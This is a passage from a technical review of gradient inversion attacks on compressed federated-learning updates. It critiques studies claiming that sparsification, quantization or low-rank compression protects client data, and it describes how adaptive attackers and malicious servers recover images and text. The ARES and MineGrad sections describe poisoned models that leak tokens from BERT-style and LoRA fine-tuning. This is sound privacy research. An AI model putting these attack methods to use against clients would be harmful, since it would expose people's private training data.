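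The attacker compares a full dummy gradient with a message that is missing entries, so even the real image no longer matches perfectly. For the earlier update (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4), top-2 sends (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6, 0, 0). The real image scores 0.2625, the sum of the squares of the four dropped entries. An image whose gradient was (0.8, −0.1, 0, −0.6, 0, 0.1) would score 0.02, and the search would rank it above the real image even if the two looked nothing alike. If the attacker compared only the two entries that were sent, the real image would score zero again.

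### How experimenters score a reconstruction

The simplest score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

so an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.0001 gives 40. A higher PSNR means a closer copy.

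The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. If the two images have mean brightness μ and μ′, variances v and v′, and covariance s, then

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. With LPIPS, a lower score means a closer match and therefore more leakage.

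A poor score doesn't always mean that the image is safe. As the first section showed, a single-layer model can leak a photograph's negative. If the negative has the same average brightness as the original, its SSIM is close to −1, which is a worse score than random noise gets, but anyone can invert the negative to recover the photograph.

The attack may also have been poor. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested one attack on uncompressed gradients, with no other defence, from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The attack succeeded on 23% of the images within 100 steps when the dummy image started as random noise. Changing only the starting image, to a small random patch repeated across it, raised the success rate to 98%.

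### The first thresholds

Zhu and colleagues attacked a randomly initialised 56-layer image classifier, ResNet-56, after replacing one of its standard functions with a smoother one to suit the attack. They set between 1% and 70% of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest. Zeroing up to 10% made almost no difference to the reconstructed images. Flaws became visible at 20%, which they judged by eye to be the limit for recognisable images.

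Lowering the numerical precision to 16 bits, in either of two formats, left the images exposed. Rounding to 8-bit integers stopped the attack, but the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.3% to 53.7%. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 also stopped the attack but lowered accuracy further, to 45.3%.

Sparsification seemed to reduce accuracy much less than either. Zhu and colleagues noted that existing methods could drop more than 99% of a gradient without losing accuracy, far more than the roughly 20% their attack tolerated. The 99% figure came from earlier work on compression, which used methods that compensate for the dropped entries. If clients keep those entries in a memory of the kind described earlier, the entries reach the server in later rounds, so an experiment on a single gradient does not account for them.

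Wei and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2020, attacking 100 images from each of four datasets with ten random seeds and up to 300 steps per attack. The client sent only the largest entries and stored the rest until they had grown large enough to send. The table shows the lowest tested compression level at which the attack failed on every image.

| Dataset | Model | Classes | Entries dropped | SSIM at that level | Accuracy without and with compression |
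|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet | 10 | 40% | 0.89 | 95.7%, 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-20 | 10 | 50% | 0.52 | 86.3%, 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | ResNet-20 | 100 | 90% | 0.02 | 67.0%, 66.8% |
| LFW (faces) | LeNet | 106 | 90% | 0.004 | 69.5%, 67.6% |

The thresholds vary with the number of classes rather than the model. LeNet's threshold is 40% with 10 classes and 90% with 106, and ResNet-20 shows a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues suggest that with more classes, the gradient's information is concentrated in fewer entries, so dropping the small entries removes less of it.

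The MNIST row is odd, because an SSIM of 0.89 is a good likeness. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it converged, meaning the distance between the two gradients fell below a preset limit such as 0.0001. Their published algorithm compares the full dummy gradient with whatever the client sent. Under that rule, the attack can find exactly the right image and still count as a failure, because the dropped entries keep the distance above the limit. The reported thresholds may therefore partly measure how much of the gradient lies in the small entries. Even with half the gradient entries removed, the MNIST images remained fairly close to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.81.

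*Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, concludes that no single compression ratio will protect every dataset. It takes its thresholds from the 2020 experiments, so it doesn't add independent evidence for them. It also points out that a client compresses only after training locally. Someone who has broken into the phone can read the gradients of individual examples before compression, and these are the easiest to invert.

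A developer can't use such a threshold without knowing how it changes with the client's data, which the developer is not supposed to see. The threshold also changes with the attack.

### A stronger attack needs far fewer entries

*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta et al., 2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack, which compares gradient directions and favours smooth images. It also gave the attacker the correct labels and the batch-normalisation statistics, the averages and variances that the network computes from the client's batch.

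With these advantages, the attacker could still recover recognisable images when the client dropped 90% of the entries. Huang and colleagues estimate that stopping the attack may take a sparsity of 99.9%, at which accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.6%. For MNIST and a smaller network, their estimate is 99.99%. They say Zhu and colleagues recommended 70%, but Zhu and colleagues put the limit at about 20% in their 2019 paper, so the gap between the two attacks is even wider than Huang and colleagues say.

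The LPIPS scores for single images show how gradually the protection arrives.

| Entries dropped | Test accuracy | Average LPIPS | LPIPS of the best reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.36 |

At 90%, the attack's best result (0.14) was closer to its original image than the average result without compression (0.19). An average over 50 images doesn't show how exposed the person in the best-reconstructed image is.

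Larger batches made the attack harder. With 32 images in a batch, the average score was already 0.45 without sparsification and rose to 0.52 with 90% sparsification. Huang and colleagues consider batches smaller than 32 unsafe. They estimate that attacking a batch takes a quarter of an hour on one 2018-era graphics card, with or without sparsification.

The assumption that the attacker has the batch-normalisation statistics is questionable, because clients need not share them. When the attacker lacked them, the average LPIPS for batches of 16 rose from 0.41 to 0.49 on uncompressed gradients. In this experiment, withholding the statistics hindered reconstruction more than dropping 90% of the gradient entries, which raised LPIPS only to 0.46 when the attacker still had the statistics.

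Huang and colleagues suggest that sparsification should help because a vector is generally hard to recover from a compressed version of it. But the attacker wants the image and doesn't need to recover the missing part of the gradient. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a client that drops 99.9% of the entries still sends about 11,000 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072. This doesn't prove that recovery is possible, because the numbers sent may carry overlapping information and the equations that link them to the pixels are hard to solve. But at least for a single image, the failure at 99.9% can't be explained simply by the client sending fewer numbers than the image contains.

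### PowerSGD and top-k

More recent experiments with a similar attack seem to show that compression can protect privacy after all. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, compared uncompressed training with top-k sparsification and with PowerSGD, which compresses differently.

PowerSGD treats the gradient of each layer as a matrix M with n rows and m columns, and approximates it as

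M ≈ PQᵀ,

where P has n rows, Q has m rows, and both have only r columns. The number r is the rank. The client sends P and Q, which together contain r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a 512 × 4,608 matrix, the size of a large layer in ResNet-18, rank 1 means sending 5,120 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

The six-number update can serve as a small example if we write it as a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.05, 0.4). Its best rank-1 approximation has rows of about

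(0.78, −0.21, −0.13) and (−0.62, 0.17, 0.10).

Each row is a multiple of the other, so five numbers are enough to describe both. The two largest entries are almost unchanged, but 0.4 has shrunk to 0.10 and 0.1 has changed sign. A low-rank approximation fills every position with a value that may be wrong, whereas top-k would have left some positions empty. Finding the best approximation exactly takes a lot of computation, so PowerSGD estimates the main directions of M by multiplying it by a thin matrix, which is random at first.

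Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on three datasets, using ten images for each setting. They chose how many entries top-k kept so that its messages were the same size as PowerSGD's. The table gives the average SSIM of the reconstructions.

| Compression | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| Top-k, same size as rank 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
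| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Top-k, same size as rank 50 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Compression lowered the scores in every test, and top-k usually lowered them more than PowerSGD did. Li and colleagues conclude that compressed training is significantly more resistant to this attack, though compression made little difference in most of their membership inference tests.

The CIFAR-10 column is weak evidence because the attack did badly even on uncompressed gradients. It reached an SSIM of 0.35, whereas the attack that Wei and colleagues ran in 2020 reached 0.998 on the same dataset with a different network. The scores also varied widely between the ten images (standard deviation 0.22). On MNIST, where the attack worked well, its score against PowerSGD at rank 50 was about 70% of the uncompressed score.

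Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that the attack cannot converge, because compression changes the gradient's direction and so even the real image can't match the message perfectly. In the six-number example with top-2, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the message is 0.89 instead of 1. But the attacker only needs the real image to match better than other images do, and compressing the dummy gradient in the same way would restore the perfect match.

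### FedMPDD and random projections

Rostami and Kia (2025), in *FedMPDD*, combine a new compressor with the most explicit claims about privacy in this group of experiments. The client draws m random vectors u₁, …, u_m, each with as many entries as the gradient and every entry either 1 or −1. It sends the m numbers

sⱼ = uⱼ · g,

together with the seed that generated the vectors. The server regenerates the vectors from the seed and uses the average of the products sⱼuⱼ as its estimate of g. For the six-number update and the vector (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1), the client would send 0.65, and the server would decode it as (0.65, 0.65, −0.65, −0.65, 0.65, −0.65). A single projection gives a terrible estimate, but it is correct on average over all the vectors the client might draw.

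Rostami and Kia prove that for a gradient with d entries, the expected squared error of the decoded update, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is

(d − 1)/m.

Their CIFAR-10 model has 319,242 weights. With m = 600, d/m is about 532, so the error is typically 23 times as long as the gradient. They also observe that m equations cannot determine d unknowns if m is smaller than d. Many gradients fit the same message, and the server can't tell which one the client had.

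Both statements are about the gradient, and ambiguity about the gradient need not carry over to the image. For example, suppose a single-layer MNIST classifier with all its weights at zero is trained on one digit whose label the server knows. The gradient has 7,850 entries, but each is either a known constant or a known multiple of one of the 784 pixels. Each number the client sends therefore gives a linear equation in the pixels, and 784 independent equations determine the image exactly. Most of the other candidate gradients in the 7,850-dimensional space could not have come from any image.

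Rostami and Kia do give a lower bound on the error in the image:

E‖v − v̂‖² ≥ (d − 1)‖g‖² / (mL²),

where v is the real image, v̂ is the attacker's reconstruction, and L limits how fast the gradient can change as the image changes. The bound covers only an attacker who compares an uncompressed dummy gradient with the decoded update. The server has the seed, so it could project the dummy gradient onto the same vectors and compare the m numbers directly, and the bound does not apply to that attack.

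Even for the attacker it covers, the last step of the proof assumes that the gradient of the attacker's image exactly matches the decoded update. There may be no such image, because the decoded update is typically 23 times as long as the real gradient and almost perpendicular to it. If the match is not exact, the remaining mismatch has to be subtracted from the bound, which can reduce the bound to zero.

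Repeated training rounds weaken the argument further. If a client's gradient stayed the same, T rounds would give the server Tm equations, and Rostami and Kia prove that the gradient remains ambiguous only while T is smaller than d/m. For the CIFAR-10 model with m = 600, the limit is 532 rounds. They report that 100 clients sent 1.32 gigabytes in total before the model reached 60% accuracy. At four bytes per number, that is about 5,500 rounds, roughly ten times the limit. Real gradients change from round to round, which makes the server's task harder, but the theorem does not guarantee protection for most of this training run.

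The proof that training converges also conflicts with the privacy result. The proof assumes that the decoded update is at most slightly longer than the gradient, but under the privacy result it is about 23 times as long. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Rostami and Kia cite, preserves the length of the short message after scaling, not that of the decoded update. In practice, training worked and used far less bandwidth than the 472 gigabytes needed without compression.

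The measured results look better for FedMPDD. The experiments used GI-NAS, a 2025 attack that generates the dummy image with a neural network and searches for a suitable network design. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

| Method | SSIM of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| No compression | 0.96 |
| QSGD, 8 bits | 0.93 |
| Top-k, k = 600 | 0.91 |
| FedMPDD, m = 2,000 | 0.22 |
| FedMPDD, m = 600 | 0.14 |

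FedMPDD defeated this attack, and on MNIST with a LeNet model its scores were below 0.03. However, top-k and FedMPDD with m = 600 both send 600 numbers, not counting positions and seeds, so the difference in their scores may come from the decoded message that the attack uses. Top-k keeps exact values, and its update points roughly the same way as the gradient, whereas FedMPDD's decoded update is mostly error to anyone who doesn't use the seed.

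The top-k result is stronger evidence against the general claim about compression. With k = 600, the client drops 99.8% of the entries, yet the reconstruction still scored 0.91. Li and colleagues measured at most 0.03 for top-k on the same dataset, and Wei and colleagues reported in 2020 that dropping half the entries was enough to protect the data. These studies used different networks and attacks, so no single factor explains the gap. But a developer who relied on either earlier result would have greatly overestimated how well top-k protects this model. The 8-bit result also differs from that of Zhu and colleagues, who found in 2019 that 8-bit integers stopped their attack.

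### From one failed attack to a limit on all attacks

Although a successful reconstruction proves that the message contained enough information to recover the image, a failure shows only that a particular search, with its starting image, stopping rule and assumptions, did not find it. These experiments can therefore measure how much compression hinders a given attack, which is useful if the attacker has only that attack and limited time. They cannot set a limit on what someone could recover with a better attack, including one published years after the client sent its update.

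Setting such a limit takes a theorem about every possible method of reconstruction. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* comes closest among the work on sparsification. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) analyses a two-layer network whose gradient already contains noise of size σ. For inputs with d entries, a hidden layer of m units and a pruning ratio p̂, it proves that the error of even the best possible attack is at least of order

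σ · √(d / ((1 − p̂)m)).

Dropping 90% of the entries raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2, and dropping 99% raises it by a factor of 10. For a fixed pruning ratio, the bound has the same order as with no defence, and it is zero when σ is zero. The theory also does not prove that sparsification fails. The paper's guarantee for its attack assumes randomly distributed weights, and dropping the smallest entries breaks that assumption, so the analysis does not establish how well the attack works on a sparsified gradient.

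*Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) also relies on noise. It looks for the best entries to drop, but adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the remaining entries in order to carry out the analysis.

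## Reconstruction experiments where the attacker adapts to the compression

The server knows how the clients compress their updates, so it can compress its dummy gradient in the same way before comparing the two. The search then shrinks

‖φ(∇ℓ(x′, y′; w)) − φ(g)‖²,

where φ is the client's compressor. If φ is deterministic, or if the server knows its random seed, the real image scores exactly zero, however much φ discards.

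### How an attacker adapts to each compressor

For sparsification, the attacker compares only the positions it received. In the six-number example, where top-2 sent only 0.8 and −0.6, the real image and the false one that previously scored better now both score zero. Adapting stops the search from penalizing the real image for entries that weren't sent, but it doesn't recover those entries. Whether the search then finds the real image depends on how many entries were sent and what the attacker knows about images in general.

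The empty positions also give the attacker some information. Top-k keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, so no dropped entry can be larger than the smallest one sent, here 0.6. The attacker can rule out any image whose gradient has 0.7 in the second position.

Rounding is harder to copy, because a slight change to the dummy image usually leaves every rounded entry the same, and the search gets no hint of which way to move. The attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function of similar shape. With stochastic rounding, even that may be unnecessary. Let Q(g) be the rounded gradient, which equals g on average. For any dummy gradient g′, the average distance over the random rounding is

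E‖g′ − Q(g)‖² = ‖g′ − g‖² + E‖Q(g) − g‖².

The last term is the same for every dummy image, so the real image still scores best on average, even if the attacker ignores the rounding. Top-k lacks this property because its errors always set entries to zero and never cancel out.

### Photographs from three-bit, sparse and sign-only updates

Yue and colleagues designed the best-known attack of this kind, for an honest-but-curious server. They call it ROG, short for reconstruction from obfuscated gradients. It has four steps:

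1. The attacker works out the labels, starts from a random image and shrinks it by a factor of four in each direction. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, and the small version has 3,072.
2. The attacker enlarges the small image again by smooth interpolation and computes its gradient.
3. The search adjusts the 3,072 numbers until this gradient is close to the client's message.
4. A neural network cleans up the enlarged result.

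The first step leaves the search with far fewer unknowns but loses fine detail. The clean-up network then fills in plausible detail. Yue and colleagues shrank and blurred public photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, added noise, and trained the network to restore the originals.

Without the clean-up network, the attack produced blurred images with some visible structure after 100 steps. The images were unrecognisable without the small representation, even after 20,000 steps and a clean-up. Using both parts lowered the average LPIPS score from 0.7 to 0.2 (lower means a closer match) and cut the number of steps from about 10,000 to 100.

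The setting was harder for the attacker than most in the previous section. Each client trained on a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs at 128 × 128 pixels for five local epochs before sending its update. Yue and colleagues treat an epoch as one step over all the client's images, so the server saw the sum of five steps, four of them taken at weights it never received. The 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues had used, failed here even on uncompressed updates.

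ROG reconstructed recognisable images from updates compressed with a 3-bit uniform quantizer, with 3-bit QSGD, and with top-k sparsification that dropped 95% of the entries. The evidence is mainly pictures, which Yue and colleagues describe as visually similar to the originals. All the compression results come from a small five-layer LeNet, although on uncompressed updates the attack worked about as well against two deeper networks as against LeNet.

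The attack in these three tests wasn't strictly adaptive, because the published objective compares the full dummy gradient with the compressed message. The improvement came from a narrower search and from knowledge of what photographs look like. This comparison makes little difference for QSGD, because its errors average to zero. For top-k, comparing only the received positions might have worked even better.

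Yue and colleagues did adapt the attack to sign compression. They minimised

‖tanh(g′) − sign(g)‖²,

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that approaches −1 for very negative numbers and 1 for very positive ones. Most gradient entries are tiny, and for tiny numbers tanh(v) is almost equal to v. Writing s for the vector of signs and d for its length, the distance is then roughly

d − 2 g′·s + ‖g′‖².

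A dummy gradient lowers this loss when its entries have the right signs, and larger entries count for more. The signs don't record the sizes of the gradient's entries, and the recovered images had weak contrast, which Yue and colleagues corrected with a standard image-processing step. The main object and the layout of the background were then visible. The average SSIM was 0.37, lower than the 0.52 that Wei and colleagues recorded in 2020 for CIFAR-10 images they counted as protected.

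Yue and colleagues assume the attacker knows the labels, because earlier methods can often recover them from the gradient. They also removed the batch-normalisation layers from their networks, so the results don't extend to networks that have them.

The clean-up network gives the attacker a further advantage because it was trained on other photographs from the same collection as the private ones. A server trying to reconstruct hospital scans might have no comparable training data. Such a network can also invent convincing detail that was not in the original. The blurred images from the test without the network are therefore better evidence of what can be recovered from the gradient itself, but Yue and colleagues ran that test on uncompressed updates.

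Reconstruction quality also varies within a batch, which an average doesn't show. With 128 uncompressed images, the 16 best reconstructions were clearly recognisable, while the 16 worst were barely recognisable.

A variant of the attack shows how much its apparent success depends on the metric. It passes ROG's output to an image generator, which searches for a realistic picture of the same class with a similar appearance. For a photograph of a robin, SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.29 because few pixels still matched. But the share of tags from an automatic tagging program that matched the original's rose from 25% to 60%, compared with about 25% for random pictures of the same class. The variant did badly on crowded scenes, and the faces it generated did not reveal who the person was.

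### Noisy updates and a reversed list of ε values

Yue and colleagues also attacked FedCDP, a method that clips the gradient of each example and adds Gaussian noise. When the noise was as strong as the gradient (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels), the attack recovered most of the structure of the images. When the noise had 100 times the gradient's power (−20 decibels), some structure was still visible, although the model's accuracy had dropped severely.

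The paper lists noise levels of −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0 decibels as corresponding to ε = 108, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0. That order must be backwards, because more noise gives a smaller ε. The correct ε is 108 at 0 decibels and 1.0 at −20 decibels. The clearest images therefore come from a setting with practically no privacy guarantee, so they are weak evidence against differential privacy (DP).

Even the corrected value of 1.0 is doubtful as a guarantee against the server. A signal-to-noise ratio normally compares average power per entry. For an update of d entries clipped to length C, a ratio of −20 decibels would then mean that the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of at most 10C/√d, which is 0.01C for a million weights. The Gaussian formula in the first section requires about 4.8C at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, nearly 500 times as much. If Yue and colleagues used the ratio in its normal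 sense, the faint outlines at −20 decibels are not evidence that images can be reconstructed under a real guarantee of ε = 1.

### Reading the pruning mask from the zeros

When clients prune the model itself, the server can read each client's mask directly, because a pruned weight arrives as exactly zero. The mask matters because the server computes a client's update by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. If a weight was 0.3 and the client has just pruned it, the apparent change is −0.3, which is far larger than a typical training step and isn't a gradient. Trying to match that change misleads the attacker.

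Sparse Gradient Inversion, the attack by Chu and colleagues, finds and removes the false zeros that compression leaves in the client's update, then searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the remaining entries. Their published algorithm masks only the client's update and not the dummy gradient, which is computed from the candidate image. Masking both would probably make the attack stronger.

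They tested the adapted attack on six pruning schemes with an honest-but-curious server. The data were CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and each client took a single training step per round. The standard attack already failed when clients pruned a random 20% of the weights, but the adapted attack still reconstructed data when they pruned 90%.

Pruning steadily reduced the leakage under all six schemes, and so did larger batches. In a comparison of networks with 3.8 to 25.3 million weights, larger models leaked more. Chu and colleagues measured leakage by how well the pixel values of the reconstruction predict those of the original. This measure rightly counts a photographic negative as a perfect copy. But the score describes only one reconstruction by one attack, whereas the mutual information in their theorem limits every attack.

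They then tested which weights reveal the most about the clients' data. They started with PruneFL, which had already removed 30% of the weights, and had each client withhold a further 30%, chosen by largest gradient, at random, or half by each method. Withholding the weights with the largest gradients protected the data best but reduced accuracy the most, while random selection did the reverse.

This is a problem for sparsification as a defence, because top-k sends the entries that revealed the most in this experiment. Engineers choose top-k because the largest entries are the most useful for training, and those entries appear to be the most useful to an attacker for much the same reason. PruneFL and some similar schemes likewise keep the weights with large gradients.

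The extra mask in PriPrune, the defence that Chu and colleagues propose, targets the weights with large gradients. In their tests, continuing to train these weights locally recovered much of the lost accuracy. The client learns for each weight j a probability αⱼ of withholding it. To the ordinary training error it adds a term

−Σ cⱼ · log αⱼ,

where cⱼ grows with the size of the gradient. The term is large when the client is likely to send a weight with a large gradient. A second term penalises withholding in general, since otherwise the client would send nothing. On FEMNIST, PriPrune cut the leakage of PruneFL by 36.3% with no loss of accuracy.

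### Sentences from 1% of a gradient

The clearest comparison between the two kinds of attacker comes from text. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) attacked clients who fine-tune BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to classify sentences. Their attack, Grab, assumes an honest-but-curious server and alternates between two searches. The first adjusts a numerical representation of the words, as an image attack adjusts pixels. The second tries the words found so far in different orders.

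Two common training practices weaken earlier attacks on text. Clients often freeze the layer that turns words into numbers, so the server never receives its revealing gradient. They also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Grab treats the unknown dropout pattern as extra variables to search for.

To adapt to sparsification, Grab sets to zero the entries of the dummy gradient that are zero in the client's message. Feng and colleagues ran the attack with and without this one change. The table gives word recovery as a ROUGE-1 score, where 100 means all the words match, in any order. Model quality is given as a correlation, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guesswork.

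| Entries dropped | Model's quality | Grab, adapted | Grab, not adapted | Best result of earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 75.9 |
| 75% | 0.72 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 89.4 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 87.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 85.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With the adapted attack, dropping 99% of the entries lowered the score by less than two points, while the model lost about two fifths of its quality. Word order suffered slightly more, with the score for pairs of neighbouring words falling from 65.8 at 75% to 60.2 at 99%. Testing with only the unadapted attack would have suggested that dropping 75% of the entries makes the text safe.

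The result is less surprising given how much the client still sends. Excluding the frozen layer, 1% of BERT's gradient is several hundred thousand numbers, and the attacker uses them to recover a sentence that typically has five to nine words in this dataset.

Larger batches protected the text far better than sparsification did. On uncompressed gradients, Grab's score fell from 87.7 for a single sentence to 54.9 for a batch of 32 and 39.7 for a batch of 128. Feng and colleagues didn't report how well sparsification and large batches protect text when combined. When a gradient covers many sentences, the attacker has to recover many more words from the entries that remain, so heavy sparsification might hinder the attack more.

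### Where pruning still hindered an adapted attacker

*SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) tested several defences against an honest-but-curious server, once with a standard attack and once with an attack adapted to each defence. One defence was gradient pruning, here meaning sparsification, with 90% of the entries dropped. Against this defence, the adapted attack differed from the standard one only in applying the same pruning to the dummy gradient. On MNIST digits, this change raised the PSNR from 12.9 to 36.1 decibels, which means the average squared error per pixel fell from about 0.05 to 0.0002.

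Another defence, dual gradient pruning, drops the smallest 75% of the entries and also the largest 5%. Dropping the largest entries, which seem to reveal the most, helped against the standard attack, holding reconstruction quality to 9.7 decibels. Against the adapted attack, quality rose to 35.6 decibels, hardly different from ordinary pruning. This casts some doubt on PriPrune's strategy of withholding more of the large entries, because Chu and colleagues measured its benefit with an attack that leaves the dummy gradient unmasked.

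Luo and colleagues then ran experiments on harder data, again with an adapted attacker. The table compares updates with no defence and updates with ordinary pruning.

| Data and model | PSNR, no defence | PSNR, pruned | SSIM, no defence | SSIM, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST letters, ResNet-18 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet photographs, LeNet | 17.2 | 16.4 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
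| ImageNet photographs, vision transformer | 11.5 | 10.0 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Pruning made no real difference for handwritten letters. For CIFAR-10 photographs it more than doubled the squared error, although an SSIM of 0.69 still means a fair likeness. The LeNet row used ROG and batches of 16. Pruning had its largest effect on SSIM with the vision transformer, but there even the reconstructions from unprotected updates were poor, at 11.5 decibels.

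Pruning also made the attack less accurate on data other than images, raising the squared error by about half for motion sensor readings and by about two thirds for spoken commands. This attacker recovered less, but an error 50% higher doesn't make a recording private.

In return, the pruned models were less accurate, which Luo and colleagues attribute to useful information in the discarded entries. Dual gradient pruning, which uses error feedback, did better on images, but its accuracy was unstable on the sensor and speech data. In Huang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, stopping the attack seemed to require 99.9% sparsity, which lowered accuracy by about ten points. Across these studies, compression strong enough that it might stop an informed attacker damages the model, while the levels clients can tolerate only slow the attacker a little.

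### Changing every entry is not enough

Luo and colleagues argue instead that pruning fails because it leaves some entries unchanged, so a good defence should alter all of them irreversibly. Their method, SVDefense, replaces each layer's gradient with a low-rank approximation, much as PowerSGD does. It gives extra weight to the parts of the gradient that matter most for training. It also compresses more heavily when a client's examples come mostly from a few classes, because such clients proved easier to attack.

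On CIFAR-10, SVDefense reduced the SSIM to 0.14, lower than any rival defense did, and kept the model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues also tested a much stronger attacker, who has data similar to the client's, applies SVDefense to gradients computed from it, and trains a neural network to reconstruct images from the results. This attacker raised the SSIM only to 0.15, but raised the PSNR from 12.5 to 14.3 decibels.

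Neither test makes the simple adaptation that broke pruning, and the mathematics of the method allows it. Let W be a layer's gradient, written as a matrix, D the diagonal matrix of weights that SVDefense applies, and U the matrix of directions it keeps. What the server reconstructs is

Ŵ = D⁻¹UUᵀD · W.

This is the true gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix, which the server can compute because the client sends both D and U. The server can multiply the dummy gradient by the same matrix and compare the result with Ŵ, and the real image will match exactly.

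For example, the six-number update can be written as a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.05, 0.4). Its best rank-1 approximation keeps the direction (0.78, −0.62). Multiplying the first row by 0.78 and the second by −0.62, then adding them, gives (1.00, −0.27, −0.17). The approximation changes all six entries but preserves these three weighted sums exactly, so the attacker can compare them with the same sums for the dummy gradient. PowerSGD's messages have the same structure.

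The search may not find the real image even though that image is a perfect match, so only an experiment could show how much SVDefense or PowerSGD protects against this attacker. But altering every entry of the gradient does not by itself prevent adaptation. Adaptation depends on whether the server knows which function of the gradient it has received, and it usually does with any compressor it can decode.

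### Servers that tamper with the model

The attackers described so far only analysed the updates they received during honest training. A malicious server can choose the model's weights so that the clients' data end up in the entries it will receive.

Many such attacks exploit a property of fully connected layers, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of all its inputs. Suppose only one example activates a neuron, and let h be the list of inputs the neuron receives from the previous layer. The gradient for the neuron's weights is then δh, and the gradient for its bias (the constant added to the sum) is δ, where δ is a single number. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives h exactly. If several examples activate the neuron, the division gives a mixture of their inputs, so the server sets the biases to act as thresholds that separate the examples.

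Earlier attacks had to insert an extra layer at the front of the model, where h is the training example itself, and clients could notice the change. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the architecture unchanged and uses an existing fully connected layer deeper inside the model. The server obtains an intermediate signal from that layer and has to reconstruct the training example from it. ARES does this with sparse recovery, which looks for the simplest image, sound or text consistent with a limited number of imprecise measurements.

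Gong and colleagues report that ARES remains effective when clients quantize or sparsify their gradients. The attack's design makes this plausible. Suppose h = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) and δ = 0.1. The client's gradient is then (0.05, 0.02, 0.09) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. If top-k drops the 0.02, the server still recovers the first and third inputs exactly and lacks only the second. If the client rounds its entries, the server recovers all three inputs imprecisely. Sparse recovery is designed for missing and imprecise measurements, so moderate compression adds to a problem that the attack already handles.

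Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, attack low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method whose updates are small by design. Clients download a large pretrained model and keep its weights fixed. For selected weight matrices, they train two thin matrices, A and B, and add the product BA to the original. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, the client sends 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Some researchers have suggested that such methods protect privacy better because they expose fewer parameters.

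LoRA's low-rank gradients can offer some protection against an honest-but-curious server. Sami and colleagues discuss DAGER, a 2024 attack that recovers text from these gradients only if the whole batch contains no more tokens (words or parts of words) than the rank of the matrices. The rank is usually between 1 and 64, so most batches are too long for the attack to work.

A malicious server can get around that limit. In MineGrad, the server supplies a poisoned pretrained model and starting values for A and B. Each column of the gradient for B is then a weighted sum of all the tokens' numerical representations, in which one chosen token far outweighs the others. The server arranges this by setting the codes that mark each token's position in the text to values around 100, while the words themselves have values between −1 and 1. Each column reveals one token, so a matrix of rank r reveals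 r tokens, and the server assigns different tokens to different layers. In a 12-layer model, the attack uses every layer but the last, so at rank 8 it recovers 88 tokens. The method also recovers parts of images from vision transformers.

Such a model trains badly, and a watchful client could notice. Sami and colleagues argue that few would, because phones usually train in the background, often overnight. A client could also compare the pretrained model with a public copy, if one exists. That comparison would not expose ARES, because the attack changes weights that the server is supposed to change in every round.

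## Membership inference and inversion against compressed models

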